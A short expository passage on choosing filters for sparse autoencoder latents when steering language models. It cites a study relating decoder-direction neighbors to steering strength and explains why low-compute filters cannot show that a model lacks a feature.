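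The score used to filter latents should suit the purpose. For steering, a quick measure of a latent's effect on the next word is a better filter than an interpretability score. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the SAE's weights alone give some indication of how a latent responds to steering. Latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbors needed different amounts of steering from isolated ones, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. The link was weaker in a Llama model, at 0.27, and in a Qwen model the weights predicted only whether a latent could be steered at all.

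A low-compute filter can't establish that a model lacks something. In the example, the filter discards 10 of the 50 real latents, and later checks on the shortlist can't find them. Examining a random sample of the discarded latents helps little when real ones are so rare. If a researcher fully tests 300 of them and finds none, up to 1 percent of the rest, or nearly 1,000 latents, could still be real.
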